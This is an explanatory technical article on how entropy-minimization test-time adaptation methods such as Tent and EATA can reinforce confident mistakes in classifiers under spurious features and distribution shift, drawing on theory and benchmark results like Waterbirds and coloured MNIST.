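# When entropy minimization reinforces confident mistakes under spurious features and severe shift

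## How entropy minimization works and what it cannot see

Entropy minimization adapts a trained classifier to new, unlabeled data by adjusting the model so that its predictions on those data become more certain. It needs neither the original training data nor human annotators, and it lowers error rates on several standard benchmarks. But a classifier can be certain and wrong, and training it to be more certain can then reinforce the mistake. An entrenched error is a wrong prediction that adaptation makes more confident instead of correcting. Researchers have documented entrenched errors in systems ranging from a linear classifier with two input features to language models trained on their own confidence.

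### Distribution shift and test-time adaptation

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each class in a fixed list. Developers train it on labelled examples, and the trained model, before any adaptation, is called the source model. They then use and adapt it on unlabelled inputs, called the target data. Distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the target data.

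*Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) sorts shifts into four kinds. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but their relation to the labels stays the same, as when fog settles over a street camera. Under label shift, the mix of classes changes but each class looks as it did before. Under conditional shift, the mix stays the same but each class looks different. Under concept shift, the same inputs get different labels, for instance because annotators follow a new convention. Most test-time methods address covariate shift. Some of the hardest cases involve a spurious feature, which correlates with the label in the training data but has no correlation, or the opposite one, in the target data.

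Test-time adaptation updates a model on unlabelled target data while the model is in use. Without labels, it needs another training signal, and the most readily available one is the model's own output. A self-confidence objective is any training signal that rewards a model for certainty or for agreeing with itself, with no outside check. One such objective trains on the model's top prediction, called a pseudo-label, as if it were the true label. Entropy minimization is a softer version of this.

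### Tent, step by step

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For class probabilities p_c, it is H = −Σ p_c log p_c. With two classes and natural logarithms, an even split has entropy 0.69, a 90/10 split has 0.33, and a prediction with all its probability on one class has 0.

The standard test-time method is Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, built around the normalization layers of a neural network. These layers standardize each channel (one of the network's many internal features) and then rescale it with two learned numbers, a scale γ and a shift β. Tent handles the target data in batches, and for each batch it does the following:

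1. Normalize. In each layer, compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every channel over the current batch, and replace the value x by (x − μ)/σ. Tent discards the statistics stored from the source data.
2. Predict. Multiply by γ, add β, carry the result through the rest of the network and read off the class probabilities.
3. Compute the entropy of the predictions in the batch.
4. Update γ and β by one gradient step that lowers this entropy. All other weights stay fixed, and the new values take effect from the next batch.

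The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. Wang and colleagues updated only these for stability as well as speed. When they updated all the parameters instead, the adapted model never outperformed the source model.

Batches also matter because the entropy of a single prediction can be reduced to zero trivially, by assigning all the probability to the class that is already most likely. Updating parameters shared by every sample in the batch makes this harder, but still possible. In the extreme form of model collapse, the model predicts the same class with certainty for every input, which also gives zero entropy.

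The original rationale for minimizing entropy was empirical. On CIFAR-100-C, a set of small photographs in 100 classes with artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, Wang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy were more often right, and that heavier corruption raised both entropy and loss. If confident predictions are mostly correct, confidence can stand in for a label. But the change in entropy during adaptation was more loosely linked to the change in loss, with a rank correlation of 0.22 across all 75 combinations of corruption type and severity.

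On CIFAR-10-C, the ten-class version, Tent cut the error at the highest severity from the source model's 40.8% to 14.3%. Most of that gain came from the first step, normalizing with the batch's statistics, which brought the error down to 17.3% with γ and β unchanged. Entropy minimization therefore contributed 3 of the 26.5 points. Its share was larger on ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of a 1,000-class photograph collection, where error fell from 49.9% with normalization alone to 44.0%.

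Wang and colleagues also reported a failure, in which Tent raised the error of a model trained on handwritten digits and then used on photographs of house numbers from 71.3% to 79.8%. In the reverse direction, Tent cut the error from 18.2% to 10.0% in one pass over the data.

### Entropy filtering

Entropy filtering adapts only on low-entropy predictions, on the assumption that these are the trustworthy ones. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022) introduced a version called EATA. It gives zero weight to samples whose entropy H is at or above a threshold E₀ and weights the rest by exp(E₀ − H), so the most certain samples count most. EATA also skips samples whose outputs resemble those it has recently used, and it penalizes large changes to parameters that matter for the original data.

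Tan, Chen and colleagues (2024) motivate the filter with an experiment in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*. They took ImageNet-C images with moderate noise, on which the source model was 27.6% accurate, and ranked them by entropy. They then adapted the model on only part of the ranking and measured its accuracy on all the images. Low-entropy samples helped more than high-entropy ones, and adding samples with very high entropy could lower accuracy. They attribute this to unreliable gradients from uncertain predictions. In *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, a low entropy threshold left too few samples to learn from, while a high one admitted samples with harmful gradients.

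The filter selects predictions by certainty, so it removes uncertain mistakes but keeps confident ones and gives them extra weight. It also does nothing about overconfidence, which Tan and colleagues measured with expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, normalization alone gave 33.7% accuracy with a calibration error of 2.7%. EATA reached 48.4% accuracy, but its confidence exceeded its accuracy, with a calibration error of 14.3%.

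### The gradient contains no label

Two classes are enough to see what each sample contributes to the update. Let z be the logit, the network's raw score for class 1 against class 0, and let p = sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) be the probability of class 1. The entropy is

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

Differentiating by p gives dH/dp = log((1 − p)/p). Since z = log(p/(1 − p)), this is just −z. The sigmoid has derivative dp/dz = p(1 − p), and the chain rule multiplies the two:

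dH/dz = −z p(1 − p).

Gradient descent moves z in the opposite direction to its gradient. The gradient is negative when z is positive and positive when z is negative, so each update moves z further from zero. Each sample therefore pushes its own prediction further toward the class it already favors, whether or not that class is correct, because the true label y does not appear in the formula.

Supervised training with the cross-entropy loss has the gradient p − y, which does depend on the label. The table compares the two gradients for three predictions that favour class 1.

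| p | z | Entropy gradient | Supervised gradient, true class 1 | Supervised gradient, true class 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | −0.10 | −0.40 | +0.60 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | −0.20 | −0.10 | +0.90 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | −0.05 | −0.01 | +0.99 |

Take the middle row and suppose the prediction is wrong. A label would push the logit down with strength 0.90. Entropy minimization pushes it up with strength 0.20, exactly as it would if the prediction were right. (Training on pseudo-labels has the same defect: its gradient is the "true class 1" column whatever the truth.)

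The entropy gradient is zero at p = 0.5, largest near p = 0.82, and shrinks again as p approaches 1. An undecided sample's own loss therefore barely changes its prediction, and moderately confident samples account for most of the update. A mistake at p = 0.99 contributes little to the update, but its loss also does nothing to correct it, whereas a loss using the true label would produce a large corrective gradient.

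With more than two classes, the derivative for class k is −p_k (log p_k + H), so a gradient step on the logits raises the score of every class whose probability exceeds e^(−H). The leading class always exceeds this threshold unless all classes are exactly tied, in which case the logits don't change. The correct class's score rises only if the model already assigns that class enough probability.

Doubling every logit leaves the predicted class unchanged but lowers the prediction's entropy, unless all the logits are equal. Entropy can therefore fall during adaptation while accuracy rises, falls or stays the same.

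### Identical inputs, opposite labels

Tent uses no target labels, so it cannot improve accuracy under every possible labelling of the target images. Suppose the same images have two opposite labellings, where every image in class 1 under the first is in class 0 under the second, and vice versa. Given the same images in the same order, Tent makes the same updates and produces the same adapted model in both cases. If adaptation raises accuracy under the first labelling from 70% to 80%, it lowers accuracy under the second from 30% to 20%. In general, a gain of g points under one labelling is a loss of g points under the other, so the average change is zero. The argument does not depend on entropy, so it also applies to entropy filtering, pseudo-labels and any other procedure that uses only unlabelled inputs from the target.

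*When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) constructs a case without such a wholesale reversal. In each of two worlds, three kinds of input make up 45%, 25% and 30% of the data, and a source classifier and an adapted classifier disagree about the first two kinds. In world A, 25% of the first kind and 67.5% of the second belong to class 1, and the source classifier misclassifies 56.25% of the data and the adapted one 25%. In world B, those shares are 75% and 31.5%, and the source classifier misclassifies 21% of the data and the adapted one 52.75%. The inputs have the same distribution in both worlds, so they cannot show which world the data came from. Any rule that uses only inputs to decide whether to adapt is therefore wrong at least half the time on average across the two worlds, and more unlabelled data does not help.

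The argument does not show that entropy minimization fails in practice, because real photographs are not labeled adversarially. A model that tells cats from dogs with 70% accuracy in clear weather will not encounter a foggy city where every cat is labeled a dog. But the argument does show that entropy minimization cannot succeed from the inputs alone. It also needs some assumption that ties the labels to something the method can observe.

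One candidate is an assumption about the kind of shift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) gives the matching result for estimating a model's accuracy. Knowing the source data and the target inputs completely does not determine accuracy on the target, because the labels for given inputs could have changed in any way. The problem goes away under covariate shift if the target inputs stay within the range the source data covered, but heavily corrupted photographs will often fall outside it. Knowing only that the shift is either covariate shift or label shift is not enough, because no single method works for both.

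A one-dimensional model from Jhawar and Wang illustrates the last point. Two classes have bell-shaped distributions centred at −2 and +2 with standard deviation 1, and the source classifier puts its threshold at zero. In the target data, the overall mean is +1. If every measurement has moved up by 1, moving the threshold to the new mean cuts the error from 8.0% to 2.3%. If the measurements haven't moved but the class centred at +2 now makes up 75% of the data, the same adjustment raises the error from 2.3% to 11.9%, because the best threshold has moved down. Recentering on the target mean resembles Tent's normalization step but is much simpler. The two target distributions differ in shape, so a method that used more than the mean could tell them apart, which is not possible for worlds A and B.

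One of the two assumptions behind entropy minimization is that the source model's confidence still roughly tracks its accuracy on the target inputs. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* that entropy objectives need this, and that under severe shifts or changes in the class mix, these objectives can reinforce confident mistakes or collapse.

The second is about grouping. A decision boundary that runs through a dense region of inputs leaves many predictions uncertain, and moving it to a sparse region lowers the total entropy. If inputs of the same class sit together with gaps between the classes, that move puts the boundary between the classes. But inputs can group by something other than class, and *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) describes the method as refining whatever clusters are present in the model's features.

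Even on a single target, models with similarly low entropy can differ widely in accuracy. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO, a successor of Tent that also reweights samples, five times on heavily zoom-blurred images, adapting to one image at a time and changing only the random seed. Final entropy stayed between 0.241 and 0.249, while accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy. Five runs on one corruption are a small sample, and single-image adaptation is unusually unstable, but the spread suggests that entropy is not a reliable measure of how well adaptation has gone.

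### Why some wrong predictions still get corrected

Each sample's gradient pushes its prediction further toward the class it already favors. Tent can still correct mistakes because it sums these gradients over the batch and uses the total to update scales and shifts that all samples share. The rest of the batch can therefore change a sample's prediction.

A toy batch shows how confident samples can flip the prediction of an uncertain one. Four samples share one adjustable number, a shift added to all their logits. Three of them have p = 0.9 for class 1, and the fourth has p = 0.4, so its prediction is class 0. The three contribute gradients of −0.20 each and the fourth contributes +0.10. The average is about −0.12, so a step of size 1 raises every logit by 0.12, even though the fourth sample's own gradient would lower it. After four such steps the fourth logit has gone from −0.41 to about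 +0.09, and the prediction has flipped to class 1. From then on its own gradient reinforces the new answer. The updates are the same whether the fourth sample belongs to class 1, in which case the flip corrects an error, or to class 0, in which case it introduces one. Which happens more often depends on whether the samples that dominate the update are classified correctly, and on whether the shift that suits them also suits the others.

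Lee, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization*, looked for this effect in a real network. They ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C for 50 rounds, each a pass through all 15 corruption types, without resetting the model. For each image, they measured how adaptation changed the probability of the class the source model had chosen. Although the objective pushes the confidence of each prediction upward, the source model's choice was wrong for most of the images where this probability fell.

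The change in confidence detected errors with an AUROC of 89.42, while the adapted model's confidence itself scored only 58.29. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen correct sample scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 50. The gradients suggest a reason for the difference. Among images that the model put in the same class, the correctly classified ones had gradients pointing in similar directions, and the gradients of the misclassified ones were less aligned with them. Because most of the images were correctly classified, their gradients dominated the update.

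This is good evidence that a model can lose confidence in its wrong answers even under an objective that raises confidence. It is weaker evidence that adaptation corrects those answers, because the model may switch to a different wrong one. The model was also performing poorly when Lee and colleagues took the measurement. One round of Tent had lowered its error from 18.27% to 12.56%, but by round 50 the error was 45.84%, so at least 27% of the images must have gone from right to wrong. Confidence in the original answer normally falls when the answer changes, so some of the detector's success may come from images that the model got wrong only because of adaptation. The 58.29 also shows that after long adaptation, the model's confidence, which entropy filtering relies on, was a poor indicator of whether it was correct. EATA followed the same pattern in these tests, with an error of 12.39% after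 one round and 29.78% after fifty.

Lee and colleagues used this observation to build a different filter, which adapts only on samples where the model's confidence in the source model's answer has not fallen. They also tested it on open-set adaptation, where the target data include classes the model has never seen, so every available answer for those classes is wrong. Half of each batch consisted of unfamiliar house-number images, and the researchers measured error only on the other half, whose classes the model knew. Plain Tent's error was 27.80% after one round and 85.22% after fifty, close to the 90% expected from guessing among ten classes. With the new filter, the error after fifty rounds was 15.77%, compared with 14.10% when the unfamiliar images were left out.

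Normalization with batch statistics but without entropy minimization scored 15.73% and 14.49% in the same two settings. So over fifty rounds, the filter prevented nearly all of the damage, but little of the early gain from entropy minimization remained.

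## A linear classifier with one true and one misleading feature

Whether a batch corrects a mistake or reinforces it depends on what the shared parameters control. In a linear classifier with two inputs, these parameters are just two weights, and a short calculation shows how entropy minimization changes each one. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) analyzes this effect for a classifier that relies partly on a spurious feature. Its main result is that, under certain conditions, entropy minimization removes the spurious feature from the model and leaves only the signal feature, which correlates with the label in both the source and the target data. This happens even though the objective does not distinguish between the two features. But the paper also constructs two cases in which entropy minimization increases the model's reliance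 on the spurious feature, and accuracy fell in one of its experiments.

### The set-up

Each input consists of a signal feature x₁ and a spurious feature x₂, and the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the source data, both features correlate with the label. In the target data, x₁ still correlates with the label, but x₂ is zero-mean Gaussian noise independent of x₁ and the label. Chen and colleagues give the example of criminal reoffending data in which race correlates with the label because the sample is biased, although it doesn't in the population.

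The classifier computes a score t = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts the sign of t. The further t is from zero, the more confident the prediction. The analysis replaces entropy with the loss exp(−|t|), which has the same general shape but is easier to analyse. This loss equals 1 at the decision boundary and approaches 0 as t moves away from zero in either direction. Training on either loss had the same effect in a test on coloured digits.

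Adaptation starts from the source model's weights. Each step moves them down the gradient of the average loss over the target data and then rescales them so that w₁² + w₂² = 1. With this rescaling, one weight can grow only if the other shrinks, so the model can't lower its loss by enlarging both.

The same procedure can be described as training on pseudo-labels that are recomputed after every step. The pseudo-label ŷ is the sign of the current score, and the loss for fitting it is exp(−ŷt). At the current weights ŷt equals |t|, so the two losses have the same gradient and the weights follow the same path. Practitioners usually take more than one step before they relabel, which makes the equivalence inexact. But when Chen and colleagues simulated 50 passes of training per set of pseudo-labels, the spurious weights still went to zero, as they did under entropy minimization.

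### How the spurious weight can grow

Suppose the model ignores the signal, so that w₁ = 0. The score is then pure noise, with a standard deviation s that grows with the size of w₂. Its average loss is

L = 2 exp(s²/2) Φ(−s),

where Φ(−s) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −s. The loss is 1 at s = 0, about 0.52 at s = 1 and 0.34 at s = 2. A larger spurious weight moves every score further from zero, so the loss falls, but accuracy stays at 50%. This is the first failure case of Chen and colleagues. Once the weights have length 1, such a model has all its weight on x₂ and never leaves that point. Because the noise is symmetric, the pulls on w₁ from positive and negative scores cancel out.

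A sample with a strong signal has the opposite effect. Let a be how far the signal moves the score toward the correct class, and let s again be the standard deviation of the spurious feature's contribution. The table gives the average loss for three values of a.

| Signal part a | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 | s = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
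| 1 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

With a = 3, shrinking the spurious part from s = 2 to zero cuts the loss from 0.15 to 0.05. The loss falls because, by Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function over spread-out values is higher than its value at their mean. The function exp(−|t|) is convex on either side of the boundary, so noise raises the average loss as long as nearly all the scores stay on one side. This argument no longer applies once the noise carries many scores across the boundary, which happens around s = 3 for a = 3 and before s reaches 1 for a = 1. Beyond that point, more noise lowers the loss, as it does for a sample with no signal.

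So some samples push the spurious weight down and others push it up. At s = 1, the break-even point is a signal part of about 1.3. The net change in the weight depends as much on how strongly each sample pushes as on how many samples are in each group.

The second failure case shows that a low average loss does not determine this balance. Chen and colleagues describe a target in which the model classifies most samples correctly and with extreme confidence, while a small group has no signal. For example, if 95% of the samples have a = 10 and the other 5% have a = 0, with s = 0.5, the model is 97.5% accurate and its average loss is only 0.035. Doubling the spurious weight while keeping the signal part fixed lowers the loss to 0.026. The confident samples add about 0.00002 to the average loss because their loss is nearly flat, while the samples with a = 0 reduce it by 0.009.

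Accuracy in this example stays at 97.5% because the classifier still gets about half of the undecided samples right. But it is now more confident in its wrong answers on the other half. Entropy filtering would exclude many of these samples at the start, though not those on which the spurious feature has already made the classifier confident.

### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem of Chen and colleagues states that adaptation drives the spurious weight to zero under three premises:

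- The classes are well separated. In the target data, x₁ comes from a mixture of groups, each with a single smooth peak that is neither too wide nor too narrow, and some classifier that uses only x₁ has a low average loss.
- The source model is decently accurate. Formally, its average loss on the target data must lie below a bound proportional to the share of the smallest group.
- The source model makes limited use of the spurious feature. Its signal weights have length at least ½, and the spurious part of the score has a small variance, for instance no more than 0.03.

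If these conditions hold, the spurious weight shrinks by a constant factor at each step, so it reaches size ε in a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). The same result holds with high probability for a finite sample on the order of 1/ε⁴ unlabelled inputs.

The model with w₁ = 0 violates the third premise. The mixture of very confident and undecided samples violates the first, because its groups are isolated spikes. Chen and colleagues assume some continuum between the confident and the undecided, so that enough samples are confident and still have a gradient. The bound on the loss would also rule out this mixture if the undecided 5% count as a group. The average loss would then have to be a small fraction of 0.05, and the mixture's average of 0.035 is far too high.

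The theorem guarantees that adaptation removes the spurious weight, but not that the final model is accurate. Although the second premise is described in terms of accuracy, the formal condition contains no labels. Flipping the sign of every weight reverses every prediction and leaves exp(−|t|) unchanged. A model that is confidently wrong on nearly all the target data can therefore satisfy the premises, and adaptation will remove its spurious weight and leave it wrong.

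The constants are also much stricter than "decently accurate" suggests. For groups shaped like a standard normal distribution, the formula in the proof requires an average loss below one billionth. Typical scores would have to exceed 20, while the noise within each group has a standard deviation of 1. Hardly any real classification problem has classes that far apart.

A second theorem, for the simpler case of one Gaussian signal feature, does guarantee the best possible accuracy if the source model's error starts below a threshold. If all the noise has variance 1 and the weights have length 1, the threshold is about 0.6%, so the source model would have to be about 99.4% accurate. Yet in a simulation by Chen and colleagues with this kind of noise, accuracy rose from 95.9% to 97.5%, the best any classifier can achieve on those data. The weights on the two spurious coordinates fell from 0.33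 to 0.

The simulation succeeded outside the theorem's range because all its features were equally noisy. Every set of weights of length 1 then produces the same amount of noise in the score, so the only way to lower the loss is to increase the signal part. With unlimited data, any start better than chance would lead to the same optimum. Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*, proved a result for this symmetric setting with finite data and a wider class of noise distributions. They too require the initial error to be below a constant, which is under 0.2% for Gaussian noise. The proofs in both papers require these thresholds, but adaptation may still succeed from a much less accurate start.

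### Coloured digits and faces

To test the theory on neural networks, Chen and colleagues coloured the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. They made two colour channels from each grey image by multiplying it by a number c for one channel and by 1 − c for the other. In the source data, c came with probability p from a range reserved for the image's digit, and otherwise from anywhere between 0 and 1. In the target data, c was always random. They trained a small three-layer network on the source images until it converged, minimized entropy on unlabelled target images, and measured accuracy on held-out target images.

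With p = 95%, accuracy on the target rose from 82% to 91%. With p = 97%, it fell from 72% to 67%, even though the source model had 98% accuracy on held-out source images.

Going from 95% to 97% removes about two fifths of the images that teach a network to use shape, which are those whose colour is uninformative. The 20,000 source training images included about 1,000 of these in the first case and about 600 in the second, and this reduction was enough to lower the starting accuracy by ten points. The target data were constructed the same way in both runs, so the different outcomes come from either the source model or the training schedule. The successful run lasted 300 epochs (passes through the data) and the failed one 50. The shorter run doesn't explain why accuracy fell, but it's unclear whether the decline would have continued with more training.

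If this network has a threshold, the two runs place it between 72% and 82%. They cannot show that the threshold depends on accuracy rather than on reliance on colour, because a model that relies more on colour is also less accurate when colour is random. The range is also rough, because Chen and colleagues give a single figure for each condition, without repeated runs.

Chen and colleagues looked more closely at the mechanism in a two-class version, with digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9, where accuracy rose from 94% to 96%. They coloured each of 10,000 grey test images at random 1,000 times and recorded the network's scores. In theory, adaptation should keep the sign of the average score, move the average further from zero and narrow the spread due to colour. All three predictions held for 9,251 of the images.

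The agreement was weaker among the images whose prediction changed. Adaptation corrected 349 mistakes, of which 271 fitted the theory, and introduced 86 new ones, of which 45 did. In those 45 images, the network's average answer over all colours was wrong, and the original prediction was right only because of the image's particular colour. Adaptation reduced the influence of colour, so the prediction became wrong. An image can therefore lose its correct answer even when adaptation works exactly as the theory describes, and the method helps only if the network's answer from shape is right more often than wrong.

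The third experiment used CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces, to test gender prediction. In the source data, every man was blond and no woman was. The target had 57,000 unlabelled photographs with the dataset's natural mix of hair colours. Accuracy rose from 81% to 88%, and a random sample of the images whose predictions were corrected showed mostly blond women, men who were not blond, and people with hats or unusual hairstyles. This is good evidence that the network came to rely less on hair colour, but weaker evidence that entropy minimization alone was responsible, because Chen and colleagues kept training on the labelled source photographs at the same time. Hair colour also kept its natural correlation with gender in the target, whereas the theory assumes that the two are independent there.

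### Why starting accuracy is not enough

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023) used the same loss and update to study stronger spurious features in *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*. They point out that the limited-reliance premise fails whenever the spurious correlation is strong, because any classifier trained directly on the source data will then depend far more on the spurious feature than on the signal.

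In Garg and colleagues' model, the signal feature equals a fixed margin m for one class and −m for the other, apart from noise in irrelevant directions. The spurious feature has d coordinates, which all equal the label in the source data and are independent noise in the target. Training on the source data gives the signal and the spurious direction weights in the ratio m to √d. If the noise has standard deviation 1, the source classifier's accuracy on the target is Φ(m²/√d). Garg and colleagues proved that self-training from this classifier ends at 50% accuracy if m is at most 0.5, and at 100% if m is at least 1. In their main example, with m = 0.5 and d = 20, the source classifier is 52% accurate on the target and self-training makes it slightly worse.

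The number of spurious coordinates affects where the model starts but does not appear in these two conditions. As a result, two models with almost the same starting accuracy can end up at opposite extremes:

| Signal margin m | Spurious coordinates d | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 50% |
| 1 | 20 | 59% | 100% |

The loss at the two extremes helps to explain the difference. A classifier that uses only the spurious direction has a loss of 0.52. One that uses only the signal has a loss of exp(−m), which is 0.61 for m = 0.5 and 0.37 for m = 1. With the smaller margin, a classifier with chance accuracy therefore has a lower loss than a perfect one, because the signal is reliable but too weak to produce confident predictions.

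The starting point still matters. With m = 0.5, the perfect classifier is at a shallow local minimum of the loss, and the spurious one is at a deeper minimum. Computing the loss for every split of the weights shows that it peaks between these minima at an accuracy of about 92%. A classifier that starts above this accuracy reaches 100%, and one that starts below it falls to 50%. With m = 1, there is no peak between them, and any classifier that starts better than chance succeeds. The threshold for starting accuracy in this model can therefore lie anywhere from 50% to over 90%, depending on the target data.

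More generally, expanding the loss around the spurious-only classifier shows that entropy minimization gets stuck there exactly when the spurious feature has a larger variance in the target data than the signal feature. Near this classifier, entropy minimization shifts weight to whichever feature varies more, whether or not it predicts the label, because variation produces scores far from zero, which have low entropy.

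Garg and colleagues propose improving the starting point for self-training with contrastive pretraining, which trains a network on unlabelled data to give similar features to altered versions of the same input and different features to different inputs. In their model, this amplifies the signal relative to the spurious feature without removing it, and self-training then removes the classifier's remaining reliance on the spurious feature. On eight image benchmarks, average target accuracy was 48.9% with source training alone, 57.0% with self-training, 62.4% with contrastive pretraining and 67.6% with both.

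Self-training alone beat the source model on all eight benchmarks, including one where the source model was only 21% accurate. These runs used FixMatch rather than the bare objective. FixMatch keeps the labelled source loss, trains only on confident pseudo-labels and requires a heavily altered image to receive the same label as a lightly altered one.

Such additions matter because a neural network can change its features, whereas the linear model can only reweight the two it is given. When Garg and colleagues let plain self-training update the features as well, accuracy fell below that of contrastive pretraining alone, which they attribute to the network memorizing confident but wrong pseudo-labels. With the FixMatch additions, accuracy exceeded that of pretraining alone. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) gives guarantees for deep networks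 when self-training also requires consistent predictions on altered inputs, assuming that the examples of each class connect to one another and stay apart from those of other classes. Garg and colleagues object that such analyses describe the best solution to the objective but don't show whether step-by-step training reaches it.

The composition of the unlabelled data can also matter. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses a strong model that learns from a weaker model's pseudo-labels. The strong model's advantage over its teacher shrinks as the labelled and unlabelled data differ more in their share of minority examples, which are those that go against the spurious pattern.

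Without spurious features, lower starting accuracy can accompany larger gains. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compared three methods on CIFAR-10-C and found that Tent had its largest advantage on the noisiest and most severe corruptions. Tent did slightly more harm than renormalization alone on a few mild changes of appearance, where the source model was already accurate. Noise and blur make an image harder to read, but they don't give the model an alternative feature to become confident about. The linear model also leaves out targets where the spurious feature points to the wrong class rather than to neither class.

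## Bird backgrounds and digit colours as misleading cues

In the linear model, the spurious feature becomes noise on the target data, but such a feature can also point to the wrong class. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*, tested Tent and four other existing methods on one benchmark of each kind. In Waterbirds, the background of a photograph loses its connection to the class, while in a two-class version of coloured MNIST, the colour of a digit becomes associated with the opposite class. On both benchmarks, all five methods lowered the model's accuracy on its weakest group of images.

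### The two benchmarks

The Waterbirds images show birds from one photograph collection on backgrounds from another, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. In the target data, the background is not correlated with the class.

The task in coloured MNIST is to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. The lower digits are green by default and the higher ones red, but the colour disagrees with the class in 20% of the training images and 90% of the test images. A rule that uses only colour is therefore 80% accurate on the training images and 10% on the test images. The same rule would be 50% accurate on the target data used by Chen, Wei and colleagues, where the colours are random.

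Each benchmark has two classes and two values of the spurious feature, which makes four groups, such as landbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

Lee, Jung and colleagues tested three methods besides Tent and EATA. SAR filters by entropy, as EATA does, and also looks for parameter values near which entropy changes little. MEMO makes many altered copies of an image and minimizes the entropy of the average prediction across them. SENTRY uses altered copies to decide which predictions to trust and balances the predicted classes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

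| Method | Coloured MNIST, average | Coloured MNIST, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source model | 63.40 | 20.05 | 83.16 | 64.90 |
| Tent | 57.06 | 9.80 | 82.95 | 54.14 |
| EATA | 60.81 | 17.98 | 82.38 | 52.38 |
| SAR | 58.37 | 12.36 | 82.60 | 53.41 |
| MEMO | 63.77 | 6.23 | 82.34 | 50.47 |
| SENTRY | 63.23 | 15.78 | 85.77 | 60.90 |

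Tent halved worst-group accuracy on coloured MNIST and cut it by almost 11 points on Waterbirds. EATA lost much less than Tent on coloured MNIST, but on Waterbirds both EATA and SAR did slightly worse than Tent, which has no filter.

In a second laboratory, Nguyen Phuong, Nguyen The Minh and colleagues (2026) reran Tent, EATA and SAR for *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* and got worst-group scores that were all within one point of the originals.

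### How an average hides the damage

Tent lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds by only 0.21 points, but it lowered worst-group accuracy by 10.76. Nguyen Phuong and colleagues describe the average on these benchmarks as the mean over the four groups. If Lee, Jung and colleagues computed it the same way, and the same group was worst before and after adaptation, the other three groups must have gained about 3.3 points on average. Relying more on the background would produce this pattern, because birds in their usual surroundings become easier to classify and some of the others harder.

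Average accuracy can rise even when worst-group accuracy falls. In the rerun by Nguyen Phuong and colleagues, Tent raised average accuracy on Waterbirds from 81.81% to 83.63%, while worst-group accuracy fell from 62.90% to 54.99%. In the original tests on coloured MNIST, MEMO slightly improved average accuracy but cut worst-group accuracy by more than two thirds.

*Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger gap on Waterbirds, with a stronger source model. NOTE, a method that changes how the normalization layers adapt, lowered average accuracy by less than two points, from 92.14% to 90.22%, but it lowered worst-group accuracy from 70.87% to 41.12%.

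On coloured MNIST, a mean over groups also overstates how well the model does. Digits with a misleading colour make up 90% of the test images but only two of the four groups, so they get only half the weight.

### How much of the damage comes from entropy

Lee, Jung and colleagues compared Tent only with the unadapted model, so their scores do not separate the effect of entropy minimization from that of normalizing with batch statistics. Chen, Du and colleagues also scored normalization alone:

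| Waterbirds | Average | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source model | 92.14 | 70.87 |
| Batch normalization statistics only | 91.20 | 61.78 |
| Tent | 91.66 | 63.50 |
| EATA | 91.53 | 63.14 |
| SAR | 91.27 | 62.10 |

Here the whole loss occurs at the normalization step, and entropy minimization then recovers 1.7 points of it. A likely reason is that the target data combine birds and backgrounds in different proportions from the training data. This difference can make recentring harmful, as in Jhawar and Wang's one-dimensional model. Chen, Du and colleagues did not test this explanation.

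The split may differ for the weaker source model that Lee, Jung and colleagues used. Still, Tent's 10.76-point loss on Waterbirds does not by itself show that entropy minimization reinforced errors. Better evidence comes from examining which samples the model is confident about, and from changing which samples it adapts on while leaving the normalization step unchanged.

### The most confident predictions were the least accurate

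Lee, Jung and colleagues tested the assumption behind entropy filtering on the worst group of Waterbirds. They sorted the group's images by entropy and split them into quarters. The quarter with the lowest entropy, which EATA weights most heavily, had the lowest accuracy.

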